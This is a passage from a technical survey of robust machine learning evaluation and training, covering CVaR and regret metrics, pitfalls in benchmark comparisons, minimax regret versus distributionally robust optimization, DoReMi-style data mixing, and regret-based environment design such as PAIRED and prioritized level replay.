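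When a method is tested on the distribution it trained on, there is no shift, and its average score measures learning. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is the case for domain randomization in Craftax, a survival game used as a benchmark. The same test is a frequency shift for an adaptive method, because that method trained on a different mix of scenarios.

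Gilewicz and colleagues' main random test has the opposite imbalance. They draw terrains uniformly, then shrink every feature to a quarter of its distance from flat ground, since most of their robots almost never succeed at full difficulty. Without this shrinking, the slope, stairs, bumps, blocks and trenches would all fall within the reduced range in only about 1 in 1,000 draws. The test terrains are therefore much closer to those used by methods that train on easy terrain than to those used by full-range domain randomization. They also report results at full difficulty, which is the distribution full-range randomization trains on.

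Even on a large sample, an average doesn't show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few scenarios that may be common in deployment.

### CVaR of success

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a measure from finance, where it gives the average loss in the worst cases. Rutherford and colleagues apply it to success rates, with the following protocol:

1. Draw random scenarios from the generator until there are 10,000 solvable ones.
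2. Run the policy for 10 episodes in each and record its success rate there.
3. Select the α% of scenarios with the lowest rates. For α = 1, that is 100 scenarios.
4. Run the policy again in the selected scenarios.
5. Report the average success rate from the second set of runs.

They do this for every trained policy at several values of α, then report the mean and standard error across training runs. At α = 100, the result is the ordinary average.

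The second set of runs is necessary because step 3 selects bad luck as well as difficulty. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in every scenario, so that no scenario is harder for it than another. The probability of 6 or fewer successes in 10 episodes is

1 − P(7) − P(8) − P(9) − P(10) = 1 − 0.0574 − 0.1937 − 0.3874 − 0.3487 = 0.0128.

About 128 of the 10,000 scenarios will therefore have 6 successes or fewer by chance. The worst 100 come from this group and average about 58% in the first runs. Reporting that figure would suggest a serious weakness that doesn't exist. The same scenarios average about 90% in the second runs, because their low scores in the first runs were due to chance.

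Gilewicz and colleagues get the same protection with cross-fitting. They run each scenario in two passes of four episodes, rank the scenarios on the first pass and score them on the second, then swap the passes and average the two results. In their simulation of 2,000 scenarios with a true success rate of 50%, the measured success rate for the worst quarter of scenarios is 19% when the same four episodes are used for ranking and scoring, and 49% with cross-fitting.

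Scoring the selected scenarios on a second set of runs avoids underestimating the policy's worst-case success rate, but can still overestimate it. Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time in 100 hard scenarios and 90% of the time in the other 9,900. The true average for the worst 1% is 50%. After 10 episodes in each scenario, the 100 with the lowest scores will include about 66 hard ones and 34 ordinary ones where the policy was unlucky. Their average is about 64% on the second runs, compared with 46% on the first. Running more episodes in the first stage brings both figures closer to 50%.

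This error may be large in practice. For one of Gilewicz and colleagues' robots, the W01-TEK, domain randomization has an average success rate of 84.5% across all terrains and a cross-fitted rate of 84.6% on the "worst" quarter. The success rate on the true worst quarter can't be higher than the average, so four episodes per pass were evidently too few to identify harder terrains, if there were any.

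CVaR also measures robustness to deployment shifts that change how often scenarios occur, up to a stated limit. Leaving aside sampling error, the CVaR at α = 1 is the lowest possible average success under any deployment distribution that makes no sampled scenario more than 100 times as common as it was in the sample. The worst such distribution gives each of the 100 worst scenarios a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/10,000 and leaves out all the others.

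CVaR covers very rare scenarios poorly. A maze type that occurs once in 10,000 mazes contributes about one maze to the sample. Even if the policy always fails on that type, the 1% CVaR falls by at most about one percentage point. Out-of-space shifts don't affect the score, so CVaR can't replace tests on held-out structures.

### Measured regret

A test can measure regret directly when the best possible return is known. In a maze, a search algorithm with access to the whole map can find the shortest route. Dennis and colleagues' maze reward is 1 − 0.9 × M/T, where M is the number of steps taken and T is the time limit. If the shortest route is 20 steps and the limit is 250, the best return is 0.928. A policy that takes 100 steps gets 0.64, so its regret is 0.288, even though its success rate would be perfect. A policy that never arrives gets 0, so its regret is 0.928.

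If every success gives a reward of 1 and every failure 0, the regret in a solvable scenario is 1 − p, where p is the success rate. A CVaR of 70% on solvable scenarios then means an average regret of 0.3 in the selected scenarios. As α gets smaller, this average approaches the largest regret in the sample.

Few benchmarks allow regret to be calculated exactly. Of the three environments in Monette and colleagues' experiments, only the maze has a way to compute it. In other environments, researchers can compare a policy with the best result any tested policy achieved. Apart from noise, this difference is a lower bound on regret, because an untested policy may do better.

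### Choosing a small set of informative scenarios

Testing every policy in thousands of scenarios takes a lot of time or labor if each test lasts hours or needs human players. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh et al., 2023) proposes an algorithm that selects a few test cases from a large pool. The algorithm aims to choose cases that give a policy the same score it would get on the full pool.

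The algorithm starts with a table of results for a small group of existing policies on every case in the pool. Suppose there are four cases, and each policy has the same result in case 1 as in case 2, and the same result in case 3 as in case 4. Testing only cases 1 and 3, with equal weights, then gives each policy the same score as the full test. When the results are less regular, the algorithm searches for the cases and weights that keep the error in these scores small.

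Minimizing the average error could still leave the test misleading for an unusual policy. Morrill and colleagues therefore sample N pairs, each a policy and a way of weighting the full pool, and minimize the error on the worst k of them. Setting k = N gives the ordinary average, and k = 1 with N = 100 concentrates on the worst 1%. As N grows with k/N fixed, this approaches CVaR, applied here to errors in the test score instead of failures of the policy. The weightings can represent uncertainty about deployment, such as how much a racing game's designers will care about cars leaving the track.

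The guarantee depends on the existing policies being representative. In the four-case example, a new policy that succeeds in cases 1, 3 and 4 but fails in 2 would score 100% on the short test and 75% on the full one. Morrill and colleagues recommend including both skilled and unskilled policies, preferably produced by the same kind of training as the future candidates. Their experiments cover a simple overtaking game, poker competition records and the racing simulator *Gran Turismo 7*. A short test can save a lot of work when choosing between versions of a policy, but it can't reveal a failure that the full pool would miss.

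### Misleading test scenarios

Unsolvable scenarios can make the worst-case score meaningless. If 20% of test mazes have no route to the goal, every policy has a CVaR of zero at any α up to 20, provided the worst mazes are selected perfectly. Researchers can check whether a maze has a route, but in other simulators they need a substitute for this check. Gilewicz and colleagues count a terrain as solvable for a robot if any run of any training method succeeded there at least once, and they score policies on separate episodes. The set of solvable terrains depends on which policies they trained, so they use it only for comparisons on the same robot.

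A test's highest achievable success rate may also be below 100%. Gilewicz and colleagues require a robot to finish at least a certain distance from its starting point, but some of the commands make it turn. A robot that followed its commands perfectly would reach that distance in only about 62% of runs if it were Spot, and 95% if it were Barkour. A success rate of 60% on flat ground is therefore close to the maximum for Spot but well below it for Barkour.

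If a test is too easy or too hard, all methods get similar scores, so a tie is weak evidence that they are equally robust. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls in their mazes, the differences between methods nearly disappeared. Monette and colleagues left out a robot navigation benchmark because its results were already close to the maximum.

Tuning a method on the test scenarios inflates its score through the same selection effect as in the CVaR example. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a method, all with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each in 50 independent runs. The best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. Repeating the runs would remove this error, but the chosen setting might still suit the test mazes better than other mazes. Dennis and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate set of validation mazes to choose the settings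 for their transfer tests.

### Unequal training conditions

Training methods use computation differently, so "the same amount of training" can have several meanings. In Gilewicz and colleagues' comparison, every trained policy gets the same number of environment steps. The methods with an antagonist simulate twice as many steps in total and take 1.8 to 1.9 times as long. Methods that keep a store of useful scenarios use a fifth to a quarter of their steps to score scenarios, and don't update the policy on those steps.

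Rutherford and colleagues instead matched computing time in two of their environments by giving their own method fewer policy updates. Their method needs many extra runs to find suitable scenarios, but these take little time in a simulator that can run up to 25,000 at once. On a slower simulator or a physical robot, the same runs could take up most of the training time. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) criticizes UED methods more generally for assuming unlimited interaction between the agent and the component that chooses its scenarios.

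The domain randomization baseline should be tuned as carefully as the new method. Rutherford and colleagues first tuned the learning algorithm for domain randomization, then used the same settings for every method and tuned only the parts specific to each. In robot navigation, they gave their own method 60 tuning runs and two competitors 90 and 270. The width of the random distribution needs tuning too. In Gilewicz and colleagues' Barkour experiments, just switching randomization to easy terrain raised the success rate from 20.9% to 59.5% on mild random terrain, but only from 22.3% to 28.3% on structured terrain. A baseline tuned for one test may therefore remain weak on another.

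The fewer independent training runs a study uses, the harder it is to detect small differences between methods. These runs are called seeds, after the number that starts the random generator. Dennis and colleagues' 40% success rate in Labyrinth comes from 50 trials of only five trained policies. Two policies that always succeed and three that always fail would give the same figure. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, two methods with five seeds each must differ by about 7 points to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. With ten seeds each, about 5 points is enough.

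Large variation can even make a bad method look like one of the best. Gilewicz and colleagues list every method whose average isn't significantly below the highest. For the W01-TEK, where the highest average is 91.2%, the list includes a method with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, but not one with 90.2% and 0.7 points. The first method's results vary so much that its 20.9-point gap from the highest average isn't statistically significant. Gilewicz and colleagues also make many comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so some of the significant differences are probably due to chance.

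### What a convincing comparison reports

- The training range or distribution, and whether each test scenario is common, rare or impossible under it.
- How the researchers checked that test scenarios are solvable, and the highest score any policy could get.
- Average success and CVaR on fresh samples, with separate runs for selection and scoring, as well as results on held-out structures.
- Regret, wherever the best return is computable.
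- Environment steps, policy updates and computing time for each method, including any extra agents and scoring runs.
- The number of tuning runs per method, the scenarios used for tuning, and a domain randomization baseline with a tuned range.
- The number of seeds, the spread between them and the number of statistical comparisons.

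## Weighting training data by regret in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled with what they show. The dataset is fixed, so the designer only decides how much weight each part of it gets and doesn't need to generate new scenarios. A scenario here is a group of examples, such as the patient records from one hospital, or more generally any reweighting of the dataset.

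Supervised learning uses a loss instead of a return, so the counterpart of regret is excess loss, the model's loss on some data minus the lowest loss achievable on that data. This lowest loss, or floor, is usually above zero because the inputs don't fully determine the answer. For example, two patients with identical records may survive for different lengths of time, and no model can predict both correctly.

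### The largest loss and the largest excess loss

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) selects the model whose largest expected loss over a family of test distributions is smallest:

min_f max_P R_P(f),

where R_P(f) is the expected loss of model f under distribution P. This is the maximin rule with loss in place of return. In group DRO, the family consists of K known groups, and the rule minimizes the loss on the worst one. Adding mixtures of the groups to the family doesn't change the result.

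Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, apply the minimax regret rule instead. They subtract the floor of each distribution before comparing:

min_f max_P [R_P(f) − min_f′ R_P(f′)].

The comparison model f′ comes from the same class as f, so if the designer uses linear models, the floor is the lowest loss of any linear model.

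An example with two groups shows the difference. Group A is noisy and has a floor of 0.40, while group B is easier and has a floor of 0.10.

| | Group A | Group B | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Loss of model 1 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Loss of model 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Excess loss of model 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Excess loss of model 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

DRO selects model 1, although that model's loss in B is three times the floor, because the loss is still lower than any loss achievable in A. The excess-loss rule selects model 2, whose loss is 0.04 higher in A and 0.18 lower in B. Model 2 also has the lower average loss whenever B makes up more than about 18% of deployment.

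The earlier guarantee for mixtures of scenarios also applies here, since no single model can have a lower loss on a mixture than the average of the group floors. Model 2's loss is therefore at most 0.05 above the floor of any mixture.

Agarwal and Zhang give an example of how noise can lead DRO to a poor prediction. A model predicts a 0-or-1 outcome by a single number f, with squared error as the loss. In deployment the outcome is 1 with some probability μ between 1/2 and 1. The expected loss is (f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ), where the second term is noise that no prediction can remove. This noise is greatest at μ = 1/2, so DRO selects f = 1/2, which has an excess loss of 1/4 if the outcome is always 1. The excess-loss rule selects f = 3/4, whose excess loss is at most 1/16.

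They also give an example in which DRO arguably chooses better. A specialist model has a loss of 0 on one distribution and 1 on another. A second model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90, and a third has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. The lowest losses on the two distributions are 0 and 0.40, so the largest excess losses are 0.60 for the specialist, 0.50 for the second model and 0.51 for the third. The excess-loss rule therefore selects the second model, while DRO selects the third. The second model's loss is 0.01 lower than the third's on the first distribution but 0.50 higher on the other. Without the specialist, the lowest loss on the first distribution would be 0.50, and the excess-loss rule would also select the third model. Chernoff objected to this dependence on added options.

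A high floor can itself be a concern. If group A's floor is high because a hospital keeps poor records, its patients suffer from the errors even if no better model was achievable. Excess loss excludes these errors, so a designer who cares about them should also track the raw loss, and may do more good by improving the records than by reweighting them.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

In practice, the designer has n examples from one training distribution and none from the test distributions. Agarwal and Zhang describe each test distribution by a weight function w, which gives how many times as common each example is in the test distribution as in training. They minimize the largest excess loss over these weightings of the sample.

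Their main theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes at a limited rate as the prediction changes. It also assumes that no weight exceeds a bound B and that the family contains finitely many weight functions. With high probability, the selected model f̂ then satisfies, for every w in the family,

Regret_w(f̂) ≤ min_f max_w′ Regret_w′(f) + O(√(σ²d/n) + Bd/n).

Here σ² is the largest mean squared weight, and d grows with the complexity of the model class and the logarithm of the number of weight functions. The first term on the right is the smallest worst-case regret that any model in the class could achieve, and the second accounts for the added regret from learning from a finite sample.

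The proof first shows that the measured excess loss is within some small ε of the true excess loss for all models and weightings at once. The largest true excess loss of f̂ is therefore at most ε above its largest measured excess loss. This measured loss is no higher than that of the best model in the class, which is at most ε above the best model's largest true excess loss. So the largest true excess loss of f̂ is at most 2ε above that of the best model.

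Weighting makes a dataset effectively smaller. Suppose a test distribution is spread evenly over 1% of the training examples. Each has a weight of 100, and the mean squared weight over the whole dataset is also 100, so the leading error term for a million examples is as large as it would be for 10,000 unweighted ones. Reweighting also doesn't cover an out-of-space shift.

For DRO, the corresponding theorem guarantees only that the loss under every w is at most the lowest worst-case loss any model can achieve, plus a similar error term. If some model reaches the floor in both A and B, then, apart from sampling error, the excess-loss guarantee limits f̂'s loss in B to 0.10, while the DRO guarantee allows 0.40. Agarwal and Zhang conclude that DRO is reasonable when noise levels are similar and fragile when they differ. Both guarantees are upper limits, though, and a DRO model may do much better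 than its limit.

Subtracting the floor can also help statistically, because much of the noise in two models' losses on the same examples cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. With squared loss and a convex class of models, the error term shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n if some model is close to the floor everywhere. Under the same assumptions, Agarwal and Zhang construct a case in which the DRO model's largest loss can't approach its optimum faster than 1/√n.

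The method requires a lot of computation, however. The algorithm alternates between fitting a model to the weighted data and raising the weights of distributions with high excess loss. It takes about n² rounds to match the statistical accuracy, and the work per round grows with the number of test distributions.

### Patients from 100 transplant centres

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, study data that come in known groups. They fit a separate model to each group to estimate the lowest loss achievable on that group. They then fit a single model that minimizes the largest regret across groups, where regret is the model's loss on a group minus that group's estimated lowest loss.

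Linear regression illustrates the effect of noise. With one input of variance 1, a model with slope θ has an excess loss of (θ − β)² in a group whose best slope is β, and its total loss is the excess loss plus the group's noise variance. Suppose three hospitals have best slopes of 1, 2 and 5. The excess-loss rule selects a slope of 3, halfway between the extremes, where the largest excess loss is 4. If the noise variance is 20 in the first hospital and 1 in the others, group DRO selects a slope of 1, because any other slope would raise the largest loss above 20. Its excess loss in the third hospital is then 16.

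Mo and colleagues show that group DRO collapses onto a single group in this way whenever that group's noise is large enough. If the inputs have the same covariances in every group, the excess-loss rule collapses this way only when all groups have the same best coefficients. They also extend the guarantee to new groups from the same population, with an error that shrinks as the number of observed groups and the number of examples in each increase.

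The real data cover 41,799 kidney transplant patients from 100 US centres, with 210 to 1,255 patients per centre. All of these patients had died or had their transplant fail. The task was to predict the time until failure or death from patient and donor characteristics, such as age, diabetes and how long the kidney was kept cold. Mo and colleagues held out 100 patients per centre for testing and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

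On the original data, the excess-loss rule had no advantage. All four methods had similar worst-centre regret, and ordinary regression on the pooled data did slightly better than the rest. Differences appeared when the data were altered at the centre with the largest sum of regression residuals. Adding noise to that centre's outcomes made the worst-centre regret of group DRO rise much faster than that of the other methods. Changing how patients' characteristics affected their outcomes there made pooled regression considerably worse. The excess-loss rule matched or beat the alternatives under both changes, so the experiment supports it as protection against differences between centres larger than those in the original data.

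Robust learning often still uses raw loss. Zang, Turkcan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Collection for Robust Learning Across Multiple Distributions*, consider a traffic intersection with three cameras and money to label perhaps 2,500 images. Their program repeatedly takes the next images from the camera with the highest estimated loss plus an allowance for uncertainty. If one camera's view is permanently obstructed, the program may keep spending money on its images. Their "minimax regret" is also a different quantity. It measures how far the largest loss exceeds its lowest achievable value, summed over the rounds of training, and doesn't subtract each camera's own lowest achievable loss.

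### Hard examples and wrong labels

A designer can also weight individual examples. One common approach is to train on hard examples, those where the current model has a high loss. The program draws a large random batch, computes the loss on each example and trains only on those with the highest loss. This avoids spending time on examples the model has already learnt, but it also favours mislabelled examples.

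Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the program keeps the 10% of each batch with the highest loss. In classification, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset. Once the model gives 95% to the right class, a correctly labelled example has a loss of 0.05. If a cat is labelled "lorry" and the model gives "lorry" a probability of 0.5%, the loss is 5.3. In a batch of 320, the 32 mislabelled examples have the highest losses, so the program trains only on them.

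Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, found that selection by loss did pick far more wrong labels than random selection. Their alternative looks for the example that would most reduce the loss on held-out data if the model learnt it. By Bayes' rule, adding an example with input x and label y to the training data raises the log-probability of the held-out answers by

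L(y | x; training data so far) − L(y | x; training data so far and held-out data),

where L is the loss on the new example after learning from the data named. An example is therefore most useful when the current model gets it wrong but the held-out data would have taught the model the answer.

Computing the second term exactly would mean retraining at every step, so Mindermann and colleagues use the loss of a reference model trained once, on the held-out data alone. Subtracting this from the current model's loss gives the reducible holdout loss. A mislabelled example might score 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3, because neither model predicts the wrong label well. An example that the current model has already learnt scores about 0, and one that only the reference model predicts well might score 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7.

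The table gives final test accuracy from their experiments. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Clothing-1M contains over a million clothing images from the web, many with wrong labels.

| Dataset | Random selection | High loss | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
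| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |

On Clothing-1M, the method needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random selection to reach the same accuracy. The step count overstates the saving, because the method scores ten candidates for every example it trains on, and this scoring takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step itself. Counting all computation, including that for the reference model, the method needed 2.7 times less than random selection.

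Mindermann and colleagues reason that spare machines can score candidates in parallel with training. Without spare machines, scoring uses part of the training budget. *No Train No Gain* (2023) therefore counts scoring against that budget in its main comparison, but does not count the reference model, which many training runs can share. In language-model pretraining, a small reference model takes little compute, but the large model must still process every candidate, as the compute formula in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) shows.

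The method aims to reduce average loss on data like the training data, which is a drawback under deployment shift. In a version of CIFAR-100 where 80% of the data came from 20% of the classes, the method selected the rare classes slightly less often than random selection did. The held-out data contained few examples of these classes, so the reference model did poorly on them and their excess loss looked small. Mindermann and colleagues suggest training the reference model on data without this imbalance.

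### DoReMi and the mix of pretraining text

Language models learn from text in many domains, such as web pages, computer code and court opinions, and their developers must set each domain's share. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple rules, equal shares and shares proportional to the amount of text in each domain. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) set the shares by excess loss instead.

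The method first trains a small reference model on a default mix of data. It then trains a second small model, the proxy, while adjusting the domain weights. At each step, it computes the proxy's excess loss over the reference model in each domain, multiplies the domain's weight by the exponential of that excess loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A small correction keeps every weight above zero. The proxy then learns from the weighted losses. The average weights over the whole run become the data shares for a much larger model, which is trained in the ordinary way.

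For Model 1 from the earlier example, subtracting the reference loss changes whether A or B gets more weight. Suppose A and B start with equal weights and their losses stay constant for ten steps. Excess losses of 0.01 on A and 0.20 on B raise the weight of B to 87%. Raw losses of 0.41 and 0.30 would instead raise the weight of A to 75%, although the model has almost nothing left to learn on A.

Xie and colleagues used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters to set the mix of training data for a model with 8 billion. Choosing the mix took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model. On the Pile, a text collection with 22 domains, the new mix raised average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default mix. With the new mix, the large model reached the default mix's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of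 200,000.

The new mix raised the share of Pile-CC, a broad collection of web text, from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model predicted held-out text better than with the default mix in all 22 domains, including arXiv. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that learning from the domains in between carries over to the rest. Using only the proxy's loss, which favours hard domains, or only the reference model's loss, which favours easy ones, gave smaller gains.

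DoReMi uses the minimax regret objective but lacks its guarantee. In linear regression, Mo and colleagues show that the minimax regret model is also the ordinary least-squares model for one particular mixture of the groups, so finding that mixture is enough. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. In the earlier example of five specialists and a reliable policy, no fixed mixture makes the minimax regret choice the best on average.

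The results also depend on the size of the small models. When the proxy and reference had 1 billion parameters each, the 8-billion-parameter model still did better in every domain than one trained on the default mix, but by less than when they had 280 million. The larger proxy put the most extra weight on a different web collection, OpenWebText2, and was worse in all 22 domains than a model of its own size trained on the default mix. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the way the proxy is optimized, and suspect that several mixes may be locally optimal.

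### Data mixing in 2025 and 2026

DoReMi is still a standard baseline, but newer methods often drop the worst-case objective. *GEM* (2026) describes RegMix as fitting a regression that predicts a target score from the data mix, then using it to rank many candidate mixes. The target can be accuracy on a chosen benchmark, so the designer must know what the model is for, whereas DoReMi needs no information about later tasks.

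*LinMix* (2026) follows the regression approach with 512 proxy models of 100 million parameters, and the accuracy of its predictions depended heavily on which mixes the proxies were trained on. For 40 domains, one way of sampling the mixes gave predictions with a correlation of at least 0.94 on three benchmarks and on the loss on held-out text. A tuned version of the usual random sampling reached at most 0.68 on the benchmarks and 0.80 on the text. Accurate predictions for these four targets don't protect a domain that none of them measures.

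*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), which proposes a rival method, criticizes DoReMi for giving 61% of the weight to Pile-CC and only 7% to Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues published these shares themselves, and reported that the large model improved on questions drawn from Wikipedia even though Wikipedia's share had fallen. The paper's two more serious complaints are that DoReMi's weights fluctuated strongly during training and that finding them took over 87 times as much computation as the rival method. If the weights fluctuate, their average over the run may depend on when the run stops.

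Comparisons of this kind sometimes test a published mix instead of the method that produced it. *SampleMix* (2025) compares its approach with DoReMi and others on a seven-domain collection, but leaves out GitHub and rescales the competitors' weights to fit the remaining six domains. Rerunning DoReMi without GitHub might have given different proportions, since what a model learns from one domain affects its loss on the others.

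*Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) connects domain weighting with the selection of individual examples. It measures the share of examples selected from each domain at each step and treats these shares as an approximation to DoReMi's weights. The two approaches can then be compared directly, but similar shares don't imply similar training, because the selected examples may be unusual for their domain.

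### When the reference model is poor

A reference model needn't be good, as long as its errors are about equal everywhere. If every estimated floor is 0.1 too high, every excess loss falls by 0.1 and the ranking of models doesn't change. This may be why Mindermann and colleagues could use a reference model with 21 times fewer parameters than the main one. The smaller model sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.5 points below the main model's.

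Unequal errors in the estimated loss floors can reverse the rule's choice. Suppose the reference model saw few examples of group B and has a loss of 0.28 there, when the true floor is 0.10. Model 1's largest measured excess loss is then only 0.02, in B, while model 2's is 0.05, so the rule selects model 1 even though its loss in B is 0.20 above the true floor. A group that is rare in the reference model's data can therefore lose the protection the rule is meant to provide.

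A floor estimate can also be too low, for example when the reference model has memorized its training examples, including the wrong labels. The measured excess loss then includes noise that no model can predict, as if it could be learned. If the reference model's loss in the noisy group A is 0.20 instead of 0.40, the largest measured excess losses are 0.21 for model 1 and 0.25 for model 2, and the rule again selects model 1.

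To avoid this, Mindermann and colleagues score each example with a reference model that hasn't trained on it. When no separate held-out data are available, they split the training set in half, train a reference model on each half, and use each model to score the other half. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) notes that smaller held-out sets make the estimate less accurate.

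Fitting a separate model to each group has a similar problem when groups are small. In linear regression with p coefficients and n examples, the fitted model fits some of the noise, so the measured excess loss of any fixed model compared with it is too high by about p/n times the noise variance. The smallest transplant centre has 110 patients after the test patients are set aside, so with 11 coefficients the overestimate would be about a tenth of the noise variance. Small, noisy groups therefore get somewhat too much influence, even under a rule designed to ignore noise.

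DoReMi also introduces error by setting a token's excess loss to zero when it is negative (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose the proxy model's loss is 0.2 above the reference model's on half the tokens in a domain and 0.2 below on the other half. The average difference is zero, but DoReMi records 0.1. A domain can therefore gain weight even when the proxy's average loss is no higher than the reference model's.

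Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference model affects the weights, and they tried repeating the procedure with a reference model trained on the previous round's mix. On a dataset with eight domains, the first round gave about the same accuracy as weighting the domains equally. The second gave accuracy comparable to weights tuned on the test tasks, and the weights hardly changed in the third.

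## How high-regret scenarios are found and generated

In a simulator, the adversary supplies the scenarios that a policy trains in. Researchers have built it in three main ways: as a network that learns to construct scenarios, as a program that stores and replays the most useful randomly generated ones, and as a program that makes small changes to stored ones.

### A learned generator

Dennis and colleagues named their method PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three networks: the protagonist (the policy that the designer wants), the antagonist and the adversary. Each round has four steps:

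1. The adversary builds a maze one object at a time, placing the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles. At every step it receives the whole unfinished maze as input, along with random numbers that make its mazes vary.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several times in the finished maze.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
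4. The program updates the protagonist to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and adversary to raise it.

The adversary gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because both agents fail there. If faster solutions get higher returns, the adversary gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. With the maze reward described earlier and a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist gets 0.964 for a 10-step solution and 0.64 for a 100-step solution. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the adversary gets more reward for the one with the shorter solution. Once the protagonist has learnt to solve that maze, regret there is close to zero, and only harder mazes give the adversary much reward. Difficulty therefore rises with the protagonist's skill, without the designer having to set a schedule.

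PAIRED's adversary can learn to put obstacles in rows, building structures that random placement almost never produces. Dennis and colleagues note that the squares around the protagonist came to look like parts of a maze, although nobody had specified what a maze was.

However, the adversary is hard to train. It places many objects and then receives a single number as feedback, which makes it difficult to tell which placements mattered. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) calls this the Achilles' heel of such methods. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds that the adversary reacts slowly when the protagonist's weaknesses change, because it changes only through gradual updates. In that paper's car-racing simulator, the adversary often settled on simple tracks that happened to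 suit the antagonist. Measured regret was positive on those tracks, but they contained few of the turns that a driver needs to practise.

### Adversaries that only lower the return

Removing the antagonist and rewarding the adversary when the protagonist's return is low gives a worst-case adversary. Each obstacle that lengthens the route to the goal raises the adversary's reward, and blocking the route completely raises it to the maximum. The adversary then gains nothing by reopening the route, even though the protagonist can no longer learn anything. Early in training, it gains little by leaving a route open, because an untrained protagonist fails in both solvable and unsolvable mazes.

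Some researchers prevent this drift with limits set by hand. POET, an evolutionary method that generates terrain for a simulated two-legged walker, keeps only terrain on which the return is between 50 and 300, according to Parker-Holder and colleagues. Choosing these limits requires knowledge of the particular reward. The limits also can't distinguish impossible terrain from terrain that a better policy could cross, since both may give a return of 40.

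Dennis and colleagues also trained PAIRED on the hopper, the simulated one-legged robot whose return a worst-case adversary had pushed to zero. Over the first 300 training iterations, each adversary's maximum strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's. The task stayed feasible under PAIRED, whose adversary gains nothing by making it impossible because the antagonist would fail too. In tests with altered mass and friction, the PAIRED policy was more robust than the one trained against the worst-case adversary.

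This comparison covers only an adversary with no lasting limit on its strength. A limit could have kept the worst-case adversary weak enough for learning to continue, but an engineer would have had to tune it. Dennis and colleagues also didn't include domain randomization in the hopper experiment.

### PAIRED's results in mazes

The maze tests of PAIRED and domain randomization described earlier also included a worst-case adversary. Each success rate below comes from five protagonists with ten trials each, and Dennis and colleagues searched over the same shared settings for every method:

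| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

With only five protagonists per method, these rates are uncertain. The training records better support the claim that PAIRED teaches longer routes. Under PAIRED, the shortest path through the mazes the protagonist solved kept getting longer during training. Under the worst-case adversary, it stayed about as long as under domain randomization, even with a population of such adversaries.

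### Replaying random scenarios

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) leaves the generation of scenarios to an existing simulator and uses the policy's results to decide which ones to repeat. It gives each scenario a score based on the errors in the network's predictions of its own future return. Large errors suggest that the policy still has something to learn there. Jiang and colleagues later replaced this score with estimates of regret and changed which scenarios the policy trains on. Their version, robust prioritized level replay, works like this:

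1. Choose at random, with fixed probabilities, between drawing a new scenario and replaying a stored one.
2. For a new scenario, run the policy without updating it, then compute the score. Store the scenario if its score is high enough, and drop the lowest-scoring one if the store is full.
3. For a stored scenario, run the policy, update it on the results and compute a new score.
4. Return to step 1.

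The store is usually called a buffer. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) gives the probability of replaying stored scenario i as

P(i) = (1 − τ) · h(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ h(Sⱼ)^(1/β) + τ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ).

Here Sᵢ is the score of scenario i, h turns scores into weights, and a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. The second term depends on how long ago scenario i was last drawn. In that term, c is the total number of draws so far, and Cᵢ is the value of c at scenario i's last draw. The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

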